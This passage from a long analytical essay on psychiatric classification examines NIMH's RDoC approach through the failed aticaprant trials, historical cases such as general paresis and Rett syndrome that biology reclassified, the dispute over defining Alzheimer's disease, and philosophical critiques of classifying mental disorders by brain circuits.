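The evidence that patients felt better was weaker. The groups differed by 1.6 points on the pleasure scale, which runs from 14 to 56. The difference was significant (p = 0.035) only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a benefit but not for harm. The usual two-sided test would have given about 0.07. Fung, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KOR antagonist alters functional patch sizes in individualized brain system*, reanalysed data from the 64 people who had completed both scans. At the end of treatment, the two groups had almost the same pleasure score, 31.8 on aticaprant and 31.4 on placebo. The aticaprant group had started about two points worse, so it improved more, but the drug's advantage depends on adjusting for that difference.

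People whose striatal activity rose more also tended to improve more on the pleasure scale, but the correlation was only 0.2. Even if this link were entirely causal, raising activity by 0.58 standard deviations would improve pleasure scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations (0.58 × 0.2). A trial would need almost 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Scans are noisy, so the true link may be stronger than the measured one. If the scans had a reliability of 0.4, the expected improvement would be about 0.29 standard deviations. Either way, the trial's results had given little reason to expect a large benefit from changing this circuit.

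### What happened in the larger trials

*The opioid system in depression* reports that an early trial of aticaprant in treatment-resistant depression stopped after recruiting only eight people. The first informative test of whether the drug treats depression was a phase 2 trial by Johnson & Johnson, reported in *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist* (Schmidt, Kezic and colleagues, 2024). Patients whose antidepressant had not helped enough first added placebo for up to three weeks, then either aticaprant or placebo for six weeks. The main analysis covered the 121 people who had not improved much on the initial placebo.

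In the main group, aticaprant lowered scores on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which runs from 0 to 60, by 2.1 points more than placebo, an effect size of 0.23. Among all 166 patients, the difference was 3.1 points, an effect size of 0.36. As the theory predicted, the difference was larger in patients with more anhedonia, at 3.2 points in the main group and 5.1 among all patients. However, to avoid missing a useful drug in a small trial, the researchers had set a lenient threshold, a one-sided p-value of 0.20, which a drug with no effect would meet one time in five.

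Johnson & Johnson then ran phase 3 trials of aticaprant in depressed patients with moderate to severe anhedonia. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Parallel-group, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2025) reports the results of the first, VENTURA-1. Among the 313 patients in the main analysis, MADRS scores fell by 12.3 points on the drug and 11.4 on placebo. The difference of 0.9 points had a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 points in the drug's favour to 1.5 in placebo's. This result doesn't exclude a small benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with the 5.1 points that phase 2 had suggested for such patients.

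In March 2025 Johnson & Johnson ended its five-study aticaprant programme for "insufficient efficacy". It had listed the drug among products that might each earn $1 billion to $5 billion a year at their peak, according to pharmaphorum's *One of J&J's blockbuster depression hopes has flamed out*. The company still considered the drug safe and planned to look for other uses, according to Tablets & Capsules' *J&J Cuts Late-Stage Development Program for Depression Drug*.

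Navacaprant, another kappa blocker, did no better. In its first phase 3 trial, KOASTAL-1, patients improved by similar amounts on the drug and on placebo (Kuntz, 2025, *Navacaprant for Major Depressive Disorder Fails in Late-Stage Study*). Its developer, Neumora Therapeutics (2025), pointed to a possible benefit in women and then changed its two remaining trials in light of the first. Both of those trials failed in 2026 on their main and key secondary outcomes (Clinical Trials Arena, *Three pivotal MDD trial failures for Neumora lead to staffing cuts*).

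### Why changing the circuit was not enough

An inadequate dose is an unlikely explanation for aticaprant's failure. VENTURA-1 used the same 10 mg as FAST-MAS, and 12% of patients on the drug reported itching, compared with 2% on placebo, so it was clearly active in the body. (The itching may also have told some patients that they were on the real drug, which would tend to exaggerate any benefit.)

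In *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (2026), Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues put more of the blame on the design of phase 3. FAST-MAS recruited people with anhedonia across several diagnoses, whereas VENTURA required a diagnosis of major depression and used the MADRS as its main outcome. The MADRS also covers sleep, appetite and suicidal thoughts, so a drug that only restored pleasure might barely change the total score. FAST-MAS found almost no effect on general depression, although its patients were not very depressed to begin with.

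The company had practical reasons for these choices. American and European regulators approve drugs for a recognised disease or a well-defined feature of one, and they have never approved one for "anhedonia across mood and anxiety disorders". They also worry about pseudospecificity, or claiming that a drug treats one symptom when it only makes people less ill overall. Magaraggia and colleagues suggest seeking approval first for a symptom within a diagnosis, as the makers of pimavanserin did for hallucinations and delusions in Parkinson's disease.

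The choice of scale can't explain much of the failure, though. VENTURA-1 also measured anhedonia with a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 68, and patients gained 12.0 points on aticaprant and 10.5 on placebo, an effect size of about 0.09, similar to that on the MADRS. KOASTAL-1 included the pleasure scale from FAST-MAS as its key secondary outcome and found no significant benefit. *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment* criticizes most depression trials for measuring anhedonia crudely and only as a secondary outcome. Better questionnaires might reveal a somewhat larger effect, but the existing ones showed little sign of one.

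The possibility that the trial selected the wrong patients is harder to rule out. People may lose pleasure for many reasons, and perhaps only some have a ventral striatum that responds too weakly. The FAST-MAS researchers considered selecting participants by striatal activity, but decided they knew too little about how the measure behaved. They found that people with low activity at the start showed the largest increases, and suggested using the scan to choose patients in future. But the correlation between starting activity and change was almost as strong on placebo (−0.50) as on the drug (−0.60). Unusually low scores on a noisy measure tend to rise the second time whatever the treatment, so this is poor evidence that the scan can identify who will benefit.

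The ventral striatum may also have been the wrong target, and making it more active may do little for anhedonia. Fast-Fail was meant to make that conclusion possible, but the phase 3 evidence doesn't quite establish it. VENTURA-1 reported no brain measure, so nobody knows whether the drug changed the circuit in those patients. The effect in FAST-MAS might have been a fluke, or might not occur in people who are also taking an antidepressant. Brain scans of even some of the phase 3 patients would have helped to distinguish these explanations from a failure of the target.

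Magaraggia and colleagues still regard the early results as an illustration of how an RDoC-guided trial can reduce the risk of drug development. This seems too generous, because an early trial is meant to predict the late ones, and here the prediction was wrong. However, one drug is not enough to judge the approach, and the lenient phase 2 trial is partly to blame. A fair test would compare how often drugs succeed in phase 3 with and without a brain measure at the start. Such a comparison is a long way off, because Magaraggia and colleagues found too few RDoC-based trials, reported too inconsistently, for a systematic review. They also found no approved treatment explicitly developed on RDoC principles.

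### What the policy can miss

A treatment can work without an agreed explanation of how, as lithium did for decades. Under NIMH's rule, a trial of a therapy that halved relapses but left its named target unchanged would not count as positive, even though patients would be right to want the therapy. Researchers with a promising treatment but no convincing mechanism may also feel obliged to invent one.

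The policy also depends on choosing good targets. If the link between a circuit and a symptom comes mainly from animal studies, as it did for the kappa receptor, then showing that a drug changes the circuit is weak evidence that it will help patients. Requiring a target has the advantage of making researchers state their theory clearly enough for a trial to contradict it, but it can't make up for weak evidence behind the theory.

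Spending on mechanisms also leaves less money for effectiveness trials, which test whether treatments help ordinary patients in ordinary clinics. A drug can succeed in early trials and still be of little use in those clinics. Brexanolone, for example, quickly improved severe postpartum depression, and the FDA approved it in 2019. But it had to be infused over about 60 hours, and by 2025 it was no longer on the market.

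NIMH's guidance addresses some of these concerns. Applicants can name a target outside the brain, and the institute's funding calls cover pilot and full-scale effectiveness trials as well as early tests of new drugs and therapies. The effectiveness trials still have to name a target, and the calls don't show how many of them NIMH funds.

The policy is still in force. NIMH (2025) again described experimental therapeutics as its approach to new psychological and social treatments in a notice of 31 March. A call for early trials of drugs and brain-stimulation devices also requires this approach and accepts applications until October 2027 (OpenGrants, *Early Stage Testing of Pharmacologic or Neuromodulatory Device-based Interventions*).

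## Historical cases: syndromes that biology did reclassify

Aticaprant's developers started with a mechanism and looked for patients it could help. By contrast, doctors recognised the mental symptoms of syphilis, the success RDoC's founders cited as a precedent, long before they found the cause. The same is true of narcolepsy with cataplexy, anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis and Rett syndrome. Alzheimer's disease may be another example, but specialists disagree about whether its biology should define it.

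### General paresis

Nineteenth-century asylum doctors knew general paresis, or "general paralysis of the insane", as a dementia that often began with grandiose delusions and ended in paralysis and death. W. Ford Robertson, who directed the laboratory of the Scottish asylums, said in lectures reported in *The Pathology of General Paralysis of the Insane* (1906) that it killed nearly 2,000 people a year in English and Scottish asylums alone. He considered its course well defined but its cause unexplained.

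Syphilis was the obvious candidate for the cause of general paresis. *The Relation of Syphilis to General Paresis*, a note from 1894, reports that Frederick Peterson found a history of syphilis in 60 to 70% of patients, seven to ten times the rate in other forms of insanity. But the other 30 to 40% had no such history, and Peterson decided that syphilis only weakened the constitution, while alcohol, heredity, overwork and "excessive venery" brought on the disease. The usual drugs for syphilis also failed to help. Many doctors therefore called paresis "parasyphilitic", meaning that it followed syphilis without being a form of it. Robertson blamed a different bacterium, which he thought probably entered through the gut.

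Noguchi and Moore (1909), in *The Butyric Acid Test for Syphilis*, compared three tests of spinal fluid. The Wassermann test detects an immune reaction to syphilis, another detects extra white cells, and the third detects extra protein.

| Patients | Number | Wassermann positive | Raised cell count | Raised protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General paresis | 60 | 44 (73%) | 55 (92%) | 54 (90%) |
| Other psychoses | 34 | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 2 (6%) |

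If we count doubtful results as negative, the cell count had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 94%, far better than any scan for depression. (The paper's summary gives false positives as about 3% for all three tests, which is hard to reconcile with its table.) Noguchi and Moore also looked at patients who denied having had syphilis and showed no other sign of it. Among those with paresis or tabes, a related disease of the spinal cord, 62.5% had a positive Wassermann test, and their illness looked the same as the other patients'. Peterson's patients with no history of syphilis had probably forgotten, hidden or never noticed their infections.

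These tests showed that the patients had been infected, but not that the infection was destroying their brains. Noguchi and Moore (1913) provided the direct evidence in *A Demonstration of Treponema Pallidum in the Brain*, where they reported finding the bacterium in brain tissue. *The Passing of Parasyphilis* (1914) gives Noguchi's count as 48 of 200 brains. That 24% rate would be poor for a test, but the organisms were sparse and hard to find, and a weakened constitution could not explain their presence. *Historic evidence to support a causal relationship between spirochetal infections and Alzheimer's* reports that later researchers found more of them in patients with worse dementia. In one form of paresis, the dementia began 20 years after infection on average, which helps explain why the link was so hard to see.

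Doctors soon dropped the old label. "A certain condition is syphilitic, or it is not," wrote the Texas physician M'Glasson (1917) in *Obscure Symptoms of Syphilis and So-Called Parasyphilitic Diseases, with Discussion of Treatment*. Effective treatment took longer. Some doctors infected patients with malaria because high fevers seemed to slow the disease, and penicillin arrived only in the 1940s. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2016) report in *Clinical and neuropsychological characteristics of general paresis misdiagnosed as primary psychiatric disease* that penicillin can cure paresis if patients get it early enough, and that doctors still often mistake the disease for a psychiatric illness.

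### Narcolepsy with cataplexy

People with narcolepsy fall asleep during the day however much they slept the night before. Many also have cataplexy, in which their muscles suddenly go weak when they laugh or feel a strong emotion. Doctors had described this combination by the 1880s. Around 2000, researchers found that these patients have little or no hypocretin in their spinal fluid and have lost most of the neurons that make it. These neurons form a small cluster in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain.

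*Temporal Changes in the Cerebrospinal Fluid Level of Hypocretin-1 and Histamine* reports on 170 patients at a French referral centre. Of the 155 with definite cataplexy, 148 (95%) had low hypocretin, including 80 with undetectable levels. Of the 15 with doubtful cataplexy (for example, attacks that came less than once a year or affected only one side of the body), 3 (20%) had low hypocretin. The 95% may be a little high for patients in general, because everyone in the study carried an immune-system gene variant common in narcolepsy. *Narcolepsy in Children and Adults* gives a range of 87 to 96%.

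The test's specificity is harder to judge because low hypocretin has become part of the definition. According to *Narcolepsy as an immune-associated hypothalamic encephalopathy*, patients now qualify for "type 1" narcolepsy with either a low level or cataplexy plus abnormal sleep tests. Patients with type 2 have normal hypocretin partly because anyone with a low level counts as type 1. The difference between patients with definite and doubtful cataplexy is better evidence, since the French doctors sorted them by their attacks. In practice, laboratories get different results from the same kind of sample, levels near the cutoff are hard to interpret, and many doctors still diagnose narcolepsy mainly from the patient's history.

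For two decades the discovery did little for treatment, and patients kept taking stimulants and drugs that suppress cataplexy. Takeda then developed oveporexton, which stimulates one of the two hypocretin receptors. In a trial published in 2025, it helped patients stay awake and reduced their cataplexy. The drug makes up for the missing hypocretin but doesn't stop what kills the neurons, probably an immune attack.

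The old category of narcolepsy split into two types. Type 1 has a known biology. Type 2 covers the remaining patients, who have no cataplexy and no laboratory marker, and doctors struggle to tell them apart from people with other kinds of excessive sleepiness.

### Anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis

In 2005 doctors described four young women who had become psychotic and had antibodies against an unknown protein on the surface of neurons. Two years later, the neurologist Josep Dalmau and colleagues studied twelve women, nearly all of whom had ovarian tumours, and identified the protein as the NMDA receptor, through which neurons respond to the signalling molecule glutamate.

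*Autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders manifesting with psychosis* (Cabrera-Maqueda, Planagumà and colleagues, 2025), from Dalmau's group, reviews what researchers have learned since. The illness often starts with delusions, agitation or insomnia, and nearly half of patients first receive a psychiatric diagnosis. Most develop seizures, abnormal movements or reduced consciousness within days or weeks, but in 5 to 10% the symptoms remain mainly psychiatric. The antibodies are consistently present in spinal fluid, but a blood test misses about 15% of cases. Standard brain scans look normal in about 60% of patients.

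The evidence that the antibodies cause the illness is unusually good. When researchers gave patients' antibodies to mice, the animals lost NMDA receptors from their synapses, had trouble remembering and behaved in ways that resemble psychosis. They recovered once the antibodies had cleared. Doctors treat patients by suppressing the immune response and removing any tumour, and about 80% recover substantially, though psychiatric symptoms can last for months. In one study, clinicians assessed recovering patients without knowing about their recent neurological problems, and 14% met the criteria for schizophrenia for a time but, unlike patients with schizophrenia, got better.

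The discovery identified a new neurological disease but left schizophrenia much as it was. Some psychiatrists proposed a broader category of "autoimmune psychosis", but the evidence for it is thin. Of 164 patients whom one study placed in this category, 118 had anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis. Another 42 had no identified immune cause and varied widely in their symptoms. Several of them died, and Cabrera-Maqueda and colleagues therefore worry that the label stopped doctors from looking for the real illness in some of these patients.

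### Rett syndrome

In 1966 the Austrian doctor Andreas Rett described 22 girls with a progressive illness. According to *Epilepsy and genetic in Rett syndrome*, a Swedish-led group published the first diagnostic criteria in 1983, along with 35 more cases. Girls with Rett syndrome seem to develop normally for the first 6 to 18 months, then lose speech and the purposeful use of their hands, walk abnormally, and make repetitive hand movements such as wringing. The syndrome affects about one girl in 10,000 to 20,000.

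In 1999 geneticists found the main cause, mutations in a gene called MECP2. According to *Communication Abilities, Assessment Procedures, and Intervention Approaches in Rett Syndrome*, 95 to 97% of patients with the typical syndrome have one. The share is only 50 to 70% in atypical cases, where some of the main features are missing. (Another review, *The Newborn Screening Programme Revisited*, says 75%.)

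MECP2 mutations and Rett syndrome still don't match perfectly. *De novo mutations in SCN1A are associated with classic Rett syndrome* describes two girls who met every criterion for the syndrome but had a mutation in SCN1A, a gene whose mutations usually cause a severe epilepsy. Conversely, *Sleep Disorders in Rett Syndrome and Rett-Related Disorders* reports that MECP2 mutations in boys and men can cause anything from fatal brain disease in newborns to symptoms of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Doctors therefore still diagnose Rett syndrome from its clinical features, and *Broadening the Phenotype Spectrum of MECP2 Variants in Men* notes that a genetic test supports the diagnosis but is not necessary for it.

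No approved treatment yet corrects the gene. In 2007 the geneticist Adrian Bird and colleagues switched it back on in mice that were already ill, and many of the symptoms disappeared. Researchers have since begun testing gene therapy in patients. The first approved drug, trofinetide (2023), treats symptoms and has a modest benefit.

The DSM listed Rett's disorder alongside autism from 1994. DSM-5 removed it in 2013, although most patients had no better treatment than before.

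### Alzheimer's disease

Two groups of specialists published rival definitions of Alzheimer's disease in 2024. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews et al., 2024), from an Alzheimer's Association workgroup, defines the disease by plaques of the protein amyloid and tangles of the protein tau in the brain. One abnormal result on an accurate early marker is enough for a diagnosis, even without symptoms. The marker can be a PET scan for amyloid, a spinal-fluid test or a sufficiently accurate blood test. On this view, a person without symptoms who tests positive is at risk of symptoms, but not "at risk for a disease they already have".

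The International Working Group objects that many of these people will never become ill. Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024), in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9% chance of developing Alzheimer's dementia in his lifetime, only 1.7 times the risk of a man without it. For women of the same age, *Biological Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease Based on Amyloid Status* gives 29.3% with amyloid and 18.7% without. Dubois and colleagues would diagnose the disease only in people with positive tests who also have typical symptoms or a pattern of markers that makes symptoms likely soon. They would call most other healthy people with positive tests "at risk".

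The Association's side compares its approach to diagnosing very early cancer. Dubois and colleagues reply that such cancers usually cause symptoms on a fairly predictable schedule, but amyloid does so only in some groups. People with certain rare inherited mutations almost always develop dementia, as do nearly all people with Down syndrome. For everyone else, they think amyloid is more like high cholesterol, which doctors may treat to prevent a heart attack without diagnosing one.

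In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms* (Sperling, 2026) defends the biological definition but accepts that some people with abnormal markers will never decline, and the Alzheimer's Association workgroup advises against testing people without symptoms outside research. Still, Jack and Frisoni, who come from opposite sides, insist in *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup* (2026) that the differences are not "just semantics". The definition determines whether a healthy person is diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease.

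Better markers may narrow the gap. In *Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD* (2025), Villain, a member of the Working Group, puts the risk of progression at 5 to 31% for people with amyloid alone but describes it as close to certain for people who also have tau across the cortex. *Absolute risk of cognitive impairment by AD amyloid stages* (Hu, 2025), a study of 5,858 people, found that the amount of amyloid predicted lifetime risk better than age, sex or the best-known risk gene. Much of the Working Group's objection is therefore to treating one positive test as a yes-or-no answer.

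Blood tests make the dispute more urgent because they are easy to order. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first such test for people who already have symptoms. In a study of 499 people with symptoms, PET scans or spinal fluid tests agreed with 92% of the positive results and 97% of the negative ones, although up to a fifth of the blood results were indeterminate. These figures measure how well the test detects amyloid. Even if a test detected amyloid perfectly, a healthy 65-year-old woman with a positive result would have a lifetime dementia risk of about 29%. *From clinical judgment to biology*, a clinician's 2026 opinion article, warns that results vary between markers and laboratories, and favors the Working Group's position for everyday practice.

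Treatment has not settled the question either. In the main trial of lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, patients with early symptoms who received the drug declined by 1.2 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.7 points for those on placebo. This result supports a causal role for amyloid, but suggests that amyloid is only part of the cause or that removing it at this stage is too late.

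### What the four successes share

Four things could explain why biology succeeded in the earlier cases. Doctors had already described a narrow syndrome, a single cause had a large effect, the test could contradict the symptom label, and acting on the cause changed the illness. The cases support some of these explanations much better than others:

| | Narrow syndrome first | One cause with a large effect | Test could contradict the label | Treatment of the cause |
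|---|---|---|---|---|
| General paresis | yes | yes | yes | about 30 years later |
| Narcolepsy type 1 | yes | yes | mostly | replaces the lost signal, after about 25 years |
| Anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis | partly | yes | yes | almost at once |
| Rett syndrome | yes | yes | yes | so far only in mice |

Careful clinical description mattered a great deal. Low hypocretin was nearly five times as common in patients with definite cataplexy as in those with doubtful cataplexy, and MECP2 mutations are clearly more common in typical Rett syndrome than in atypical cases. Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis is a partial exception, because many patients had been on psychiatric wards under broad labels such as psychosis. But Dalmau's group identified the receptor by studying young women with an unusual and specific combination of psychosis, seizures and ovarian tumours.

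This is awkward for RDoC, which encourages researchers to enroll everyone at a clinic in a study and place them all on one scale. A strong effect in a few patients is easy to miss in such a mixed group, as it is in the large brain-imaging studies. But a study of everyone with a DSM diagnosis of psychosis could miss it just as easily. The doctors who found these diseases used much narrower categories than most in the DSM.

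The second condition held in every case. Paresis occurs only in people infected with syphilis, though most of them never develop it. Common psychiatric disorders look different, with genetic risk spread across thousands of variants that each have a weak effect. Amyloid falls somewhere between these two patterns, which is probably why specialists still argue about it.

The tests initially depended on symptom labels, since researchers found them by comparing patients who had a clinical diagnosis with people who did not. But each test measured something that could turn up in anyone, so doctors could later use it to overrule a diagnosis, which they can't do with a model trained to reproduce DSM labels. For example, a test could show syphilis in a patient who denied having had it, or encephalitis in a patient on a psychiatric ward.

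The treatment condition is the weakest of the four. Doctors reclassified paresis, narcolepsy and Rett syndrome years before they could treat the cause. In paresis, they took the failure of syphilis drugs as evidence that syphilis was not the cause, when the drugs were probably not clearing the infection from the brain. NIMH's rule that a trial must measure whether a treatment affects its target is meant to prevent this mistake.

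The four discoveries began with an infection, a missing group of cells, an antibody and a mutated gene, not with a circuit. Narcolepsy comes closest to a circuit disorder, but a spinal-fluid test, not a scan, revealed the cell loss in patients. In the encephalitis, researchers found the antibody first and then worked out its effects on circuits by injecting it into mice. These cases are good evidence that biology can redraw the boundaries of a syndrome, but they offer little support for RDoC's assumption that circuits are the place to look.

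### The disorders that remain

Syndromes that biology explains tend to move out of psychiatry. Paresis went to neurology and general medicine, Rett syndrome was removed from the DSM, and neurologists usually treat the encephalitis. Narcolepsy is still in the DSM, but sleep specialists and neurologists treat most patients. Psychiatry therefore lacks biomarkers partly because a disorder with a good laboratory test often stops being classified as psychiatric.

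The same process makes past successes a poor guide to the future. Suppose that 5 of 20 syndromes have a single powerful cause, and that researchers find the cause of 4. If those 4 syndromes leave psychiatry, only 1 of the remaining 16 has such a cause, so the chance that the next syndrome will turn out like paresis falls from 25% to about 6%. The real numbers are unknown, but researchers have searched for more than a century without finding such a cause for schizophrenia or depression.

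The remaining categories could still contain small groups with a distinct disease, as psychosis did. The NMDA-receptor antibody explains very few cases of psychosis. In a review of 13 studies cited by Cabrera-Maqueda and colleagues, 51 of 1,651 patients with a first episode (3%) had the antibody in their blood, compared with 0.5% of controls. But a positive blood test alone often doesn't indicate disease. The one study in that review that tested every patient's spinal fluid found the antibody in none of 105 consecutive patients, though with a sample that small, the true share could still be nearly 3%. A 2021 study, *Screening for pathogenic neuronal autoantibodies in serum and CSF*, also did not find the antibody in any of 119 spinal-fluid samples.

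Some figures are higher, such as the 5% of spinal-fluid samples (26 of 491) that were positive across ten groups of patients with a first episode. But doctors often take spinal fluid only when they already suspect encephalitis, which would raise the rate. *Prevalence of anti-NMDA receptor antibodies among adult patients presenting with first-episode psychosis* reports that only 2 of 109 patients tested in Hong Kong were positive, even though doctors chose them partly because they suspected the disease. The antibody is found in the blood of about 1% of both people with established psychiatric disorders and controls.

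The incidence of the disease gives a separate check. Between 1.2 and 2 people per million develop it each year. If about 250 per million have a first episode of psychosis each year, which is close to international estimates, the encephalitis would account for 0.5 to 0.8% of them even if every case began with psychosis. The discovery can save those patients' lives, and doctors should look for the disease when a first psychosis comes with seizures, catatonia or a bad reaction to antipsychotics. But reclassifying half of psychosis would take 50 such discoveries if each explained 1% of patients.

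Researchers have searched for more cases since 2007 and found other forms of encephalitis caused by antibodies, but these rarely look like psychosis alone. Of 46 patients with the second most common form, only 5 had psychosis without neurological symptoms at first, and all 5 developed neurological problems later. In schizophrenia itself, the most interesting leads are antibodies against NCAM1 and neurexin-1α, two proteins that help to connect neurons. About 5% of patients had NCAM1 antibodies and about 2% had neurexin-1α antibodies, and both kinds affected synapses and behaviour in mice. However, 1% of healthy people also had NCAM1 antibodies, the patients had been ill for more than 20 years on average, and nobody has tested whether immune treatment helps them.

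Most of the remaining psychiatric syndromes may need a different standard of success. Szarpak, Rybczynski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond DSM Categories* that the causes of psychiatric disorders are too widely distributed for each disorder to have its own lesion or biomarker. They would instead test whether a proposed dimension replicates, makes sense as people grow up, predicts the course of illness better than the diagnosis does, and measures something other than severity. An RDoC construct could pass all of these tests without having a single powerful cause, in which case syphilis would be a weak precedent for it.

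## Conceptual and clinical arguments against classifying by circuits

Some critics of RDoC dispute what a mental disorder is or how NIMH should spend its money. Better scanners and larger samples might eventually solve many of RDoC's problems with measurement and prediction, but on their own they would not resolve these objections. Many of the objections appeared together in February 2014, when the World Psychiatric Association's journal, *World Psychiatry*, published an article on RDoC by Bruce Cuthbert with thirteen commentaries, several of them sharply critical.

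### The dispute over reductionism

Critics often charge that RDoC reduces the mind to the brain. Cuthbert denied this in the article, pointing out that NIMH wanted researchers to study how life events and the social environment interact with development. In one of the commentaries, the Danish psychiatrist Josef Parnas found the denial hard to follow, since Cuthbert repeatedly gave "mechanistic understanding" as the goal.

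Cuthbert has the better argument here, because a mechanistic account of how childhood abuse leads to panic attacks still includes the abuse. Reductionism is a stronger claim. *Brain disorders?* (Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis, 2019) defines it as the view that biology can explain mental disorders, and adds that researchers must then be able to identify the biological fault without relying on symptoms. Doctors can do this for general paresis, because they can detect the syphilis bacterium without knowing anything about the patient's behaviour.

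Borsboom and colleagues give three reasons why a brain difference between patients and healthy people doesn't meet this standard. First, researchers found the difference by sorting people by symptoms. Second, anyone who doubts that the mind is a separate substance already expects every difference in behaviour to come with some difference in the brain. Third, as with the population scans, the illness may have caused the difference.

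Insel and Cuthbert did sometimes endorse reductionism in this sense. In a 2015 article in *Science*, which Borsboom and colleagues quote, they predicted that new tests would redefine mental disorders as "brain circuit disorders". Neither man was consistent, however. Cuthbert had denied being a reductionist a year earlier, and in a 2012 paper Insel and his co-authors wanted biology to supplement diagnosis by symptoms rather than replace it.

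The earlier distinction between Insel's and Cuthbert's versions of RDoC is therefore better understood as one between two claims than between two people. Insel's version uses circuits to define the new categories, while Cuthbert's, which Morris, Sanislow and their colleagues defend, treats them as one kind of measure among several. An objection can refute Insel's version without refuting Cuthbert's, and *What kind of science for psychiatry?* reaches roughly that conclusion. It accepts RDoC as a useful scheme for neurobiology but calls it "impoverished and conceptually flawed" as a framework for understanding mental disorders.

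### Describing experience first

Patients seek psychiatric help because their experience of themselves and the world has changed. Parnas's main objection is that researchers can't explain such a change until they have described it carefully. Philosophers call this kind of description phenomenology. The RDoC matrix has a column for self-report, but Parnas found nothing in Cuthbert's article on how to interpret what patients report.

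Parnas also blames the DSM, arguing that its checklists simplified symptoms until "hallucination" covered experiences that have little in common. If researchers scan fifty people who hear voices, and the voices are of several different kinds, the average scan may not represent any of them.

According to *Situated Psychopathology* (Brinkmann, 2025), the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs holds that the brain is an organ through which a person deals with the world, not the place where mental life happens. On this view, a brain scan of a frightened person records one part of a process that also includes their body and whatever is frightening them.

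Schizophrenia is the phenomenologists' best example. Most people never notice that their thoughts and sensations are their own, because this is part of having them. In 2003 Parnas and Louis Sass proposed that this basic sense of self is disturbed in schizophrenia. A patient may feel that a thought belongs to nobody, or feel barely present in the world. Researchers now assess such experiences with a long interview, the Examination of Anomalous Self-Experience (EASE). *Self-disorders in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Soerensen, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2025) describes the interview as covering 57 experiences in five areas, including the stream of thought, the body, and the boundary between oneself and others.

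*Basic Self-disorders Across Psychiatric Diagnoses and Risk Syndromes* (Estradé, La-Torraca-Vittori and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies that used the EASE. People with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder scored markedly higher than people with other psychoses, people with other mental disorders and healthy people. People at high risk of psychosis scored in between. Diagnostic group accounted for about 70% of the variation between the studies' average scores.

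However, we can infer little about individuals from averages. *Prevalence and assessment of self-disorders in the schizophrenia spectrum* lists the scores from a study in Melbourne, where 39 people in a first episode of psychosis averaged 79, 50 people at very high risk averaged 63, and 34 healthy people averaged 5. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen first-episode patient would score higher than a healthy person about 99% of the time, but higher than someone at very high risk only about 63% of the time.

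Another weakness, shared with the search for biomarkers, is that the evidence uses the DSM or ICD diagnosis as its reference standard. An interviewer who can tell that a patient has schizophrenia may be more likely to hear signs of a disturbed self. Estradé and colleagues, who include Parnas, repeated their comparisons using only higher-quality studies, but their quality criteria did not include blinding interviewers to the diagnosis. They also found no treatment studies, so it remains unclear whether a high score should change a patient's care.

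The theory holds that the disturbance persists after an acute psychosis. *Basic self-disorders may play a role in the development of depression*, a Norwegian study, reassessed patients seven years after a first episode of schizophrenia and found that average scores had fallen from 23.3 to 15.3. But the first interview covered the patients' whole lives and the second only the previous two years, so some fall was likely even if nothing had changed.

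Researchers can combine careful description with brain measurement. *Reduced readiness potential and post-movement beta synchronization reflect self-disorders* relates the EASE scores of patients in the early years of schizophrenia to brain signals before and after a movement. Such work can fit within RDoC. The matrix already had a construct for understanding oneself in 2014, although Assen Jablensky and Flavie Waters, who broadly supported the project, wanted it to cover experiences such as losing the sense of controlling one's actions. NIMH has since added a construct called "agency and ownership". *The RDoC Controversy* still found the domains less developed for distorted perceptions of reality and disordered speech than for depression or cognition.

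The case for describing first is strong, and the history of narcolepsy and Rett syndrome supports it. This part of the argument counts against the DSM as much as against RDoC, and Cuthbert could accept it. The EASE studies do not support the further claim that a brain measure could never explain a disturbed sense of self.

### What makes a brain state a disorder

Jerome Wakefield, a philosopher of psychiatry, argues that no amount of data on circuits is enough to determine who is ill. He defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, meaning a condition that harms the person by the standards of their society and results from a mental mechanism failing to do what it evolved to do. Brinkmann illustrates this with fear. A paratrooper about to land behind enemy lines is terrified because fear is working properly, but someone who feels the same terror every day in a safe place may have a disorder.

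Wakefield distinguishes two meanings of "validity". A category has construct validity if everyone in it has the same underlying problem, and conceptual validity if everyone in it really has a disorder. A diagnosis that mixed ten different diseases would have only conceptual validity. A category of unusually shy people whose shyness had a single, well-understood cause would have construct validity, but the people in it might not have a disorder. RDoC's founders criticised the DSM for lacking construct validity, and Wakefield thinks they overlooked conceptual validity.

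Suppose two women have the same brain scan, with a weak response to reward and a strong response to threat. Both sleep badly and have lost interest in their friends. One was widowed three weeks ago, while nothing has happened to the other. On Wakefield's view, the widow is probably healthy, because people whose minds are working normally respond to loss this way. The other woman may well have a depressive disorder. A clinician couldn't tell them apart by their scans, or by the severity of their symptoms, since normal grief is often worse than mild depression.

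A doctor using the DSM can at least ask what happened to the patient, but the DSM has not handled grief well either. The fourth edition generally had a rule against diagnosing major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death, which DSM-5 dropped. The World Health Organization has since added prolonged grief disorder to its manual.

Wakefield also accused RDoC's designers of treating high activity in a circuit as a disorder, which would make terror and orgasm disorders. This is unfair to Cuthbert, who wrote that NIMH had deliberately left thresholds out of the framework and did not assume that more activity was worse. He cited a study in which the brain's electrical response to mistakes was unusually large in moderately depressed people but not in mildly or severely depressed ones. The hope was that enough data of this kind would show where to set the thresholds.

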